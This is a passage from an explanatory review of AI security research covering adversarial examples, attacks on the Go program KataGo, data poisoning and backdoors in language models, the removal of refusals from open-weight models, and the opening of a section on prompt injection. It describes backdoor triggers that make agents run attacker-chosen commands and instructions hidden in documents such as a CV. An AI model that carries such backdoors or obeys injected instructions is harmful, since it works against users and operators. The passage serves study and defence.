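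Even a long search could miss the worst change. To see how likely this was, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images from each dataset. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that gradient-based attacks will rarely find anything much worse, but it does not prove that nothing worse exists.

### Training a model on attacks against it

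Adversarial training uses the attack as a teaching aid. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues look for parameters that make the average *worst* loss small. With *θ* for the parameters, *S* for the set of allowed changes, *δ* for one such change and *L* for the loss, the problem is

minimise over *θ*: average over (*x*, *y*) of [maximum over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*)]

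The training program takes a batch of images, searches for a damaging change to each, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the damaged versions. It then repeats this with the next batch. It has to create new attacks each time because the parameters have changed and old attacks may no longer work.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried training a network on examples from their one-step attack. On MNIST, this cut the error rate under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the noise, because random changes seldom line up with the harmful direction. But the 17.9% error rate was measured against the same attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues later found that when the permitted changes are large, networks trained on one-step attacks can learn to resist only those attacks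 and still have no resistance to the iterated search.

Training on the iterated search worked much better. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues' network kept 89.3% accuracy against their strongest attack, a 100-step search run from 20 starting points. A similar network with ordinary training fell to 6.4% under a single-step attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was the 45.8% given above, which Mądry and colleagues called "still far from satisfactory".

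### The price in computing and ordinary accuracy

Each step of the search takes about as much computation as one step of ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues used seven search steps for every update on CIFAR-10, so their training took roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. Resistant networks also have to be larger. A small network trained against the iterated search put every image in the same class, although the same network could learn the task from unaltered images.

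Adversarial training also tends to make models less accurate on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. The loss varies with the task. On MNIST, accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 98.8%, and in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments adversarial training even lowered the error on clean digits slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

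In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured how much accuracy on clean images was lost in 186 defended models published between 2018 and 2024. Where the accuracy of the same architecture after ordinary training was known, the defended models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The gap was 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, though only ten models allowed this exact comparison. Bunzel complains that papers on defences rarely report this loss, so a company that reads of 84% accuracy on clean images cannot tell whether the defence lowered accuracy by two points or ten.

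### The best results so far

RobustBench is a public ranking of defended image classifiers. It puts each one through a standard set of attacks, called AutoAttack, and lists its robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still gets right under attack. If someone later finds a stronger attack on a model, the ranking goes by the lower figure. In April 2026 RobustBench gave these results for CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 in each colour value:

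| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best on the ranking | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits* (2024) and still ranked first when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the rankings in June. Its developers trained it with 300 million artificial images, whereas CIFAR-10's training set has 50,000. On CIFAR-100, the best robust accuracy in RobustBench's table was 42.66%, and the model that achieved it scored 75.22% on clean images.

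In about seven years, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 30 points, and defended models regained much of the accuracy on clean images that early defences had lost. Scaling up current methods may not be enough to solve the problem. *Adversarial Robustness Limits* fitted curves to show how robust accuracy grows with model size, the amount of data and the quality of the artificial images. The curves level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power. This forecast applies to the training methods of 2024 and may not hold for new ones. The abstract's description of the problem as "simple, long-studied, yet still unsolved" remains fair.

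A higher figure appeared in September 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100 for a randomised network that does not use adversarial training. The developers ran these tests themselves, although they used a version of AutoAttack meant for randomised models. It would be wise to wait for others to attack the network before relying on these results, because RobustBench's table contains several defences whose scores later fell, including one that dropped from 18.50% to 7.40%.

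Whether a defence is worth its price depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose that an ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong, as the undefended model in the table does, and that all errors are equally costly. Let *a* be the ordinary model's accuracy on clean images, *c* the defended model's accuracy on clean images and *r* its robust accuracy. The two models make equally many errors when the share of attacked images is

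*p* = (*a* − *c*) ÷ (*a* − *c* + *r*)

For Mądry and colleagues' network, this gives 7.9 ÷ (7.9 + 45.8), or about 15%. The defence would have caused more errors than it prevented unless attackers had tampered with more than 15% of the images. The threshold is about 7% for the best model on RobustBench when it is compared with the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, which Bunzel gives as 99.5%. Few systems face attacks on that scale. But an attacker will choose the images where an error does most harm, so the assumption that all errors are equally harmful often fails. A defence can then be worthwhile at a much lower rate of attack.

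### Two explanations of the weakness

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because neural networks behave too linearly. Engineers build networks from parts that respond in a mostly linear way, because such networks are easier to train, so small changes add up in a network much as they do in the linear score. Before 2014, people had suspected nearly the opposite, that networks were too irregular, with pockets of wrong answers scattered among the right ones. The success of the one-step attack supports the linear explanation, as does the vulnerability of plain linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues also tracked the network's output as they moved an image steadily further in the harmful direction. Wrong answers filled long unbroken stretches of the line, rather than the scattered points expected under the older theory.

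*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account directly. Many networks consist of many exactly linear pieces joined at the edges, and one can compute where a straight line through the space of images crosses from one piece to the next. If the account were literally true, an image and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece. The test found them on different pieces, and the line between them crossed more edges than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the account's basic assumption. That is right for the strict version, in which the network is exactly linear around each image. The result does not rule out a looser version, because small changes can add up across many pieces as long as most of the pieces slope the same way.

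Even the looser version leaves something out. It explains how many small effects can produce a large one, but not why training gives a network so many small effects to exploit. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer an answer. A "feature" in their sense is any function of the image that yields a number, such as how furry the animal looks. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature *f* is useful if

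average of *y* × *f*(*x*) > 0

which means that it tends to agree with the right answer. It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the most damaging allowed change to each image. Ilyas and colleagues claim that ordinary photographs are full of features that are useful but not robust, in the form of faint patterns that go with "cat" or "dog" and that people do not notice. Training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, so it uses these patterns too, and an attacker can reverse them without altering anything a person would look at.

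In their main experiment, they took each training image, picked a new class at random, and made a tiny adversarial change so that an ordinary network assigned the image to that class. They then relabelled the image to match. A picture of a dog might now carry the label "cat", and to a person the whole collection would look mislabelled. Yet a new network trained only on this collection did well on normal, correctly labelled photographs. The tiny changes must have contained patterns that also appear in real cat pictures, because the network could not have learned anything about real cats from meaningless noise.

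In a converse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. An ordinary network trained on these images had good accuracy on both clean and attacked images, although its training included no attacks. On this account, adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images because it removes signals that help to classify them.

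This account does not cover every case, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish adversarial examples that exploit predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one network. To tell them apart, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and checked whether the altered image also changed the copies' outputs. The copies should share the original network's response to real patterns in the data, but not its quirks. A sizeable share of successful attacks were bugs when the permitted change to the image was very small, but most exploited predictive patterns when larger changes were allowed.

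Bugs are also fragile. Crawford and colleagues built examples that would not work on other networks, then randomly flipped, cropped or slightly rotated them. About 86% went back to the correct label, whereas 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label. They also repeated the experiment with rebuilt images and found much less protection than the original account suggests. At the limit of 8 that RobustBench uses, robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They attribute the gap to brittle features that remain in the rebuilt images.

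People can sometimes recognise the patterns too. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the changes that attacks on many different networks made to the same image, and found recognisable shapes, such as the outline of a frog. The changes from a single attack look like static to a person, but they may contain faint features of whatever the network mistakes the image for.

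The two explanations are fairly compatible. Ilyas and colleagues explain where the many small weights come from, and near-linearity explains why reversing all of them at once has such a large effect. Bugs account for some of the remaining adversarial examples.

### Why an attack on one model often works on another

An attacker who cannot see inside a model can train a substitute, build adversarial examples for it and try them on the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that this often works, even when the two networks have different designs or were trained on separate sets of images. The error rates varied widely. Examples built for one small MNIST network caused a 6.6% error rate in a slightly larger one, while examples built for the larger network caused a 20.3% error rate in the smaller. By comparison, somewhat stronger random noise caused no errors in either.

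Both explanations predict transfer. If networks that learn the same task end up with similar effective weights, as Goodfellow and colleagues suppose, then changing an input in a direction that causes errors in one will cause errors in others. They compared one of their deep networks with a simple linear classifier on examples that fooled both, and the two gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Random quirks would be unlikely to produce that much agreement. Ilyas and colleagues would add that the networks pick up the same brittle patterns because those patterns are in the data. Crawford and colleagues' bugs are the exception, since they are specific to one network and mostly don't transfer.

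Combining models is therefore a weak defence. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the outputs of twelve networks that differed only in their random starting points and training order. Attacks designed against the whole group raised its error rate to 91.1%, and attacks designed against one member still raised it to 87.9%.

Attacks transfer best between similar models. Mądry and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 network classified 50.0% of images correctly under a direct seven-step attack, 64.2% when the attack was built on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when it was built on a network with ordinary training, close to the 87.3% it scored on clean images. Occasionally a transferred attack works better than a direct one. One defence on RobustBench, which adds an extra component to an existing network, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. When testers added attacks built on the original network, the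 score dropped to 64.20%, which suggests that the new component had made effective attacks harder to find without removing them.

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes almost invisible patterns, each of which causes a network to misclassify most photographs it is added to. The patterns also work on other networks. An attacker who has one does not have to search for a new one for each image.

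### Road signs and real cars

An attacker on the street can't adjust the pixels in a car's camera, so they have to alter the sign itself in a way that keeps working as the distance, angle and light vary. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) showed that this is possible. The researchers designed altered speed-limit signs without access to the target system's internals, allowed for random variations in how a sign might appear, and printed them. The signs consistently fooled a commercial recognition system in a real car under real driving conditions. According to the paper, nobody had done this to a commercial system before.

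One successful attack does not show how vulnerable cars are in general. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks, which researchers had mostly tried on academic models, against a range of commercial systems. An attack could work every time against certain functions of certain systems, but most attacks did not work on other products, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested.

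A likely reason, according to the paper, is that many commercial systems store the locations of signs they detect. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign therefore has to fool the camera during the whole approach, because a single correct reading may be enough for the system to store the sign. Planting a fake sign could be easier, since one wrong reading might then stay in memory. This protection against hidden signs comes from the system around the model, and the designers may not have intended it as a defence.

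### Go programs that lose to weaker-looking tricks

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. The best programs, including KataGo, have been stronger than any human for years. KataGo improves by playing against itself, and it looks ahead through many possible continuations before each move. A program this strong can still have simple weaknesses.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. Using only legal moves, the program learned to steer the game towards positions in which a group of stones forms a ring. KataGo misjudges the danger to such groups. Unlike the attacks on images, which relied on changes too small to notice, this one worked because KataGo had rarely encountered similar positions.

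In December 2022 KataGo's developers responded with a mild form of adversarial training, starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the trick was already under way. This gradually made KataGo immune to the original adversary, but the adversary began to win again after the researchers trained it further against the improved KataGo. Each gain in win rate took more computing than it had against the undefended program, and the researchers thought it plausible that much more adversarial training would raise the computing needed to exploit KataGo to an impractical level.

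*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested that hope about a year later. By then online players had found more versions of the ring trick, the developers had added these to the practice games, and the share of such games had grown to a few tenths of a percent. The researchers trained new adversaries against the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023. One won 91% of its games when KataGo was limited to 512 steps of search per move. It used a different kind of position from the rings, one in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones. This attack weakened more than the ring attacks did when KataGo searched further ahead.

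Human experts can also learn the attacks and use them to beat a program that would otherwise defeat them easily. KataGo's extra training fixed the fault its developers knew about but left another that a new adversary could find. Adversarial training protects image classifiers better because the set of allowed changes is small and fixed in advance, and the training can search all of it. Nobody can specify a similar set of all the strange positions that a game of Go might reach.

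### Are tiny changes the right thing to test?

Most of the research on images limits the attacker to changes with a small "norm", a mathematical measure of size. In the RobustBench figures above, the norm is the largest change to any single colour value. Critics consider this limit artificial, because a change has to be invisible only if somebody is going to inspect the image, and real attackers can use a sticker, a different photograph or paint. The workshop report *Science of Safe AI* makes a similar criticism. If this criticism is right, the field has spent over a decade studying a threat that few systems face.

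Defenders of the small-norm test usually concede that it doesn't model attackers realistically, and Mądry and colleagues call for better measures of how similar two images look. They defend the test because everyone can agree on what counts as an error. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if each change is smaller than the camera or the file format can register, no sensible classifier should treat the two images differently. This certainty disappears with larger changes. For example, if a test allows changes of more than half the brightness range, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey rectangle, and no classifier could then label them all correctly.

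A second argument is that the small-norm problem should be easier than the real one. This holds only if real attackers can make every tiny change the small-norm test allows, as well as other changes such as applying stickers. A model that fails the small-norm test would then also fail against the wider set of attacks. But a vandal with a sticker cannot adjust every pixel by a chosen amount, so a road-sign system with a robust accuracy of 0% on the small-norm test might still cope with most stickers.

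The disagreement is about whether progress against tiny changes also helps against other problems, and the evidence is mixed. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence against deliberate attacks also made a network's answers steadier under ordinary disturbances, and Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network resisted attacks whose size was measured differently from those in its training. But the MNIST network's accuracy fell sharply once the changes went slightly beyond the limit used in training. KataGo's training on rings also did not protect it against the gift of two stones.

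A poor score on the small-norm test is therefore stronger evidence than a good one, because it shows that a model's answers depend on things no person would consider relevant. Results from Go suggest that the same weakness exists outside image recognition. Jailbreaks and prompt injection exploit a version of it in language models, where the attacker can write anything.

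## Poisoned training data and altered models

Building an adversarial example requires finding a weakness the model already has, but an attacker who can tamper with the training data or the finished parameters can create one. The tampering happens before anyone uses the model, and it reaches everyone who uses it later.

### Three aims of data poisoning

In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters training data. Language models are exposed to it because developers train them on more text from the public web than anyone could read. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists three results an attacker may want: lower overall accuracy, particular errors, or a hidden function.

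An attacker can lower accuracy in general by putting wrong labels on training examples. How much harm this sort of attack does depends on the share of the data that is bad. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures the harm to language models with perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text:

damage = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of a matching clean model) − 1

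If poisoning raises a model's perplexity from 20 to 22, the damage is 10%. An attack that does a lot of this kind of damage is hard to hide because it lowers the model's scores on ordinary tests.

A model's errors are harder to notice when an attacker chooses them. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) added short passages favouring one of two competitors, such as Boeing over Airbus, to the training text. When these passages made up 0.1% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words), a model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the promoted company in 71.5% of test cases, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. A general test of knowledge would probably miss this bias, but anyone who asked the model to compare the two companies could find it.

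A backdoor is even harder to find, because the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger. According to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), triggers can be faint patterns in an image, particular words or sentences, or a style of writing.

### How a trigger works, and why tests miss it

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next words of a huge body of text. It learns, for example, to continue "Merry" with "Christmas". If a few hundred documents contain a phrase that occurs nowhere else, and the same kind of text always follows it, the model will learn to link the two in the same way. The remaining documents do little to weaken the link, because none of them shows the phrase followed by anything else.

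Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because the test questions do not contain the trigger. Testers are also very unlikely to guess it. If the trigger is a three-word phrase drawn from a list of 10,000 words, there are a trillion possibilities, and a tester who tried a million of them at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. A backdoor is therefore an extreme case of the gap between average and worst-case accuracy, and only the attacker knows which inputs produce the worst case.

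### The 250-document experiment

Researchers studying poisoned pretraining data used to assume that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

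The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text, which made eight combinations of model and data. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, and they trained each setup with three random seeds, producing 72 models in total.

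The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests can be measured only after the model has learned to refuse them.

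The researchers tested each model by having it continue 300 openings from documents outside the training data, with the trigger and, as a control, without it. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50, an increase that meant the text was noticeably degraded.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. With 250, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoors also appeared at similar stages of training across model sizes, most consistently with 500 documents.

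In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues used a trigger that made the model switch from English to German. They continued training Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on. The attack needed more samples when many of them fell into the same training batch, but an attacker on the web would be unlikely to cause that.

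The Pythia model with the German backdoor scored within one percentage point of the clean model on standard benchmarks. Phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the behaviour at first, but this largely stopped after more training on clean text. A tester who guessed a similar phrase might therefore see nothing unusual.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, further training on a smaller dataset that turns a pretrained model into an assistant or adapts it to a task. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, switched language in more than 80% of triggered cases after training on between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The number needed was similar whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The behaviour planted in Llama 3.1 8B was dangerous, unlike switching language, because the trigger made the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Again, the number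 of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the dataset.

### Why a fixed number is more worrying than a fixed percentage

The poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment had an average of 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. Their share of the training data is

share = 420,000 ÷ number of training tokens

The last row of the table shows how many such documents an attacker would need in order to control 0.1% of the data.

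| | Smallest model (600 million parameters) | Largest model (13 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Share made up by 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed for a 0.1% share | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

A larger training set doesn't increase the attacker's work, because an attack requires a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed percentage of the data. A percentage requirement would protect large models, since even the 0.0035% that was enough for the smallest model would mean planting about 5,400 documents for the largest. A larger dataset also draws on more websites, so the attacker has more places to plant the same 250 documents, and the developer has to find them among many more clean ones.

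"Near-constant" is a fair but rough description. Souly and colleagues tested only 100, 250 and 500 documents, so the minimum number needed could have risen from, say, 110 to 240 between the smallest and the largest model. That would still be far slower than the growth of the training data. The bigger uncertainty is whether the result holds for other behaviours and larger models. Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and the largest model tested, at 13 billion parameters, is small compared with leading models.

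### Survival through later training

The instruction and refusal training that follows pretraining could remove a backdoor, but Souly and colleagues did not test a realistic version of this training. In their experiments, more training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Training the models on German questions with English answers, to imitate safety training, cut the backdoor to almost nothing in Pythia and to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But these examples directly addressed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted might not include suitable ones.

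Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, with more complete training after pretraining. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

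The backdoor survived all three stages of later training. One trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, which a user might include in a request without the attacker's involvement. With this trigger, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. Another trigger, a rare string of symbols, worked on only 10.5% of prompts for the largest model. Without a trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on tests of ability.

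These results do not show that 250 documents are enough to take over an agent. The 0.1% share in this experiment was roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced the number to 2,500, in a single training run, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts. Those 2,500 short documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier experiment. A complicated behaviour that has to survive later training therefore seems to need much more poison than a simple one measured straight after pretraining. It is not known whether the amount needed for such a behaviour stays constant as models grow.

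The evidence on model size is contradictory. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor, but Graf and colleagues found the opposite for their biased comparisons of companies. After instruction training, about 40% of the bias remained in a model with 65 million parameters, compared with less than 15% in one with 1.3 billion. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that one simple kind of backdoor kept up to 91% of its effect through further training in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but only 4% in one with 1.5 billion.

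Differences between the experiments may explain this. A preference for Boeing has no trigger, so general training in how to answer questions may dilute it, whereas a rule tied to one unusual string may never come up in later training. The backdoors in the 2025 paper were also planted in existing models, not during pretraining. For now, a developer can't rely on a model's size or its later training to remove poison. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned the worked solutions used to train a reasoning model. Later training on correct and incorrect solutions left the attack's success rate above 50% and made the model worse at its legitimate tasks.

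### Can an attacker get the documents into the data?

In the experiments above, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. An outsider has to publish it somewhere and hope that it ends up there. Graf and colleagues estimated the chances for comments posted on other people's websites:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

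In a sample of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 3.4% had comments. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page into plain text, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the data would have to try about 190,000 pages, which an automated campaign could manage. To plant the half a million documents used in the agent experiment, the attacker would have to try about 385 million pages.

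The estimate has several weaknesses. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, so they could not measure how many comments spam protection would stop, and they tested the filters of only one openly documented dataset. They also used natural-sounding questions and answers. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed gibberish like that used in the 250-document experiment, while about two thirds of the biased claims survived. However, they warn that a campaign could more easily saturate a language that has little text online, which would put developers of models for such languages at greater risk.

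Developers can defend against these attacks at several points. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the main text of a page and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. Hu and colleagues doubt that filters will catch everything and put more trust in controls on the agent's actions. Whatever triggers a backdoor, the agent has to run a command, and a system that requires approval for risky commands can stop it even if nobody knows the backdoor exists.

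### What a developer loses by releasing the weights

Controls of this kind work only while somebody keeps them in place. When a company runs a model on its own computers, users reach the model through the company's filters, and the company can monitor requests and close accounts. A person who downloads an open-weight model gets the parameters without these controls. The developer cannot see what happens to the copy or recall it.

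A downloaded model's only safeguards are those trained into its parameters, such as refusals, and whoever downloads it can train it further. Many people fine-tune models for good reasons, such as adapting them to their company's documents, but fine-tuning can also remove refusals. Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request but usually leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place, so a little retraining can make that knowledge available again. Companies that let customers fine-tune a closed model face a milder form of this problem because they can inspect the customers' data and test the result.

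Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues reviewed this work and concluded that attackers could consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred training steps (adjustments of the parameters) or fewer. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes two leading methods, TAR and SEAM, as still vulnerable to simple variations of known attacks.

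Researchers test these methods in different ways, so it is hard to say exactly how long each one lasts. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a crisis of evaluation. It offers a common set of nine tampering attacks and applies them to 21 open-weight models. Developers seldom publish such tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported the results of deliberate harmful retraining before release.

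### Leaving hazardous text out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent a model from acquiring hazardous knowledge. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some with text related to biological threats and some without it. A program searched every document for terms from a blocklist. The stricter version of the filter removed between 8% and 9% of the documents. In the milder version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept those that looked harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

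They measured the result with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. The original test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on these questions, and about as well on tests of other subjects.

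O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on biological texts. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this retraining, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining. They also stayed resistant after retraining on unrelated encyclopedia articles, which quickly disabled the comparison safeguards. This matters because users who retrain a model with no bad intentions could otherwise remove a safeguard by accident.

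What a model learns in pretraining is hard to change later, which helps explain both why filtering works and why poisoning is worrying. But filtering out hazardous knowledge is probably easier than filtering out poison. A model needs many texts to learn a subject, so a filter can miss some of them and still work, while a filter against backdoors may fail if it misses a few hundred documents out of many millions.

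A filtered model can still use hazardous information if someone puts it in the prompt or the model finds it with a search tool. A second safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the information. Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for attitudes, since models trained on text without toxic language were not consistently harder to misuse. The models were small, had no instruction training and answered only proxy questions, so the result may not carry over to a leading model.

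Ten thousand steps is not much in absolute terms either. The retraining took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* puts the cost of such attacks at perhaps tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues hope that the main obstacle will be the data. The test questions and the collection of biological texts cost their creators more than $200,000 to build, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. That is plausible, but the experiment used a collection that was already built, so it does not measure how much gathering the data would slow a real attacker.

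### A robustness failure or a question of release policy?

It can reasonably be argued that robustness has not failed when someone downloads a model and deliberately removes its refusals. The holder now decides what the model is for, and it works as the holder intends. Similarly, people don't call a car fragile just because its owner can remove the speed limiter. On this view, the developer gave up control by publishing the parameters, and the only question is whether it should have published them.

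The opposing case starts from the fact that safeguards are usually meant to protect people other than whoever holds the model. If a developer says that a model will not help with biological weapons, and publishes it knowing that others can retrain it, the claim has to cover retraining. Resistance to retraining can also be measured, and O'Brien and colleagues found more than a tenfold difference between methods. When a well-meaning company accidentally removes a safeguard by training a model on company documents, that is a robustness failure by any definition, because nobody wanted the behaviour to change.

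The second view is more convincing about what to test, and the first is more convincing about what to do with the result. How much retraining a safeguard withstands is a question of robustness, and developers should test this before releasing a model because they can't withdraw it afterwards. No known method withstands a determined person with a copy of the model for long, so developers should assume that someone will remove its refusals. Whether the model is still safe enough to release then depends on what it can do without them and on who is likely to use it, which the developer does not control.

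## Manipulating language models and agents through what they read

An attacker without access to a language model's training data or parameters can still write text for it to read. The model's output depends on everything in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. An assistant's prompt may include emails, web pages and files from strangers.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party works against the user or the operator (the company that runs the service) by placing instructions in something the model will read. For example, a job applicant might hide instructions in a CV so that a recruiter's software will approve it, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it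 may be worse)*.

Many writers use the terms more loosely. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a study of a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, counts a well-known ChatGPT jailbreak as a prompt injection. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes prompt injections as inputs designed to circumvent safeguards, which covers jailbreaks too. A published success rate for "prompt injection" may therefore mostly measure how often users get around the developer's rules, and be little guide to how often strangers succeed in attacking users.

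A user might paste a contract into a chatbot and ask for a summary, without knowing that the contract contains instructions to the model. The instructions look like user input because they arrive in the same message as the user's own words. But the user did not write them and would be the victim if the model followed them, so this is a prompt injection. If the user knew about the instructions and pasted the contract to get around a refusal, the same text would be a jailbreak. The difference is who wants the model to follow the instructions, which is impossible to tell from the text or its place in the prompt.

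Some cases fit neither definition well. According to Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, people have used customer-service chatbots to write computer code. The user is working against the operator, but no third party is involved, and the developer never trained the model to refuse to write code. Security specialists often call this "direct" prompt injection, and use "indirect" for instructions contained in a document or email.

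The distinction matters most for choosing a defence. A developer can train a model to refuse help with a weapon no matter who asks, but cannot train an email agent to refuse to send email, because whether the agent should send a message depends on whether the user wants it sent or only a stranger does.

### Why instructions and data get mixed up

Databases once had a similar problem. A website might build a database command by inserting whatever a visitor typed into a search box. A visitor who typed part of a command instead of a name could then make the database carry it out. This is SQL injection, after the language in which programmers write such commands. The remedy is to send the database a command with a blank in it and to send the visitor's text separately. The database settles what the command means before it fills in the blank, so it can only treat the text as a value to look up:

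result = run(command, text)

A language model has no separate place for the text. The software around it joins the operator's instructions *s*, the user's request *u* and the document *d* into one sequence of tokens, and the model calculates

*P*(next token | *s*, *u*, *d*)

All three parts enter the same calculation, and how much each affects the result depends on patterns the model learned in training. Developers insert markers to show where each part begins. These markers are also tokens, so they can make the model less likely to follow instructions in a document but cannot rule it out.

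Removing every instruction from the documents would not work either, because a user may want an agent to follow an installation guide or do what a colleague asks in an email. The same sentence can be a legitimate request in one case and an attack in another.

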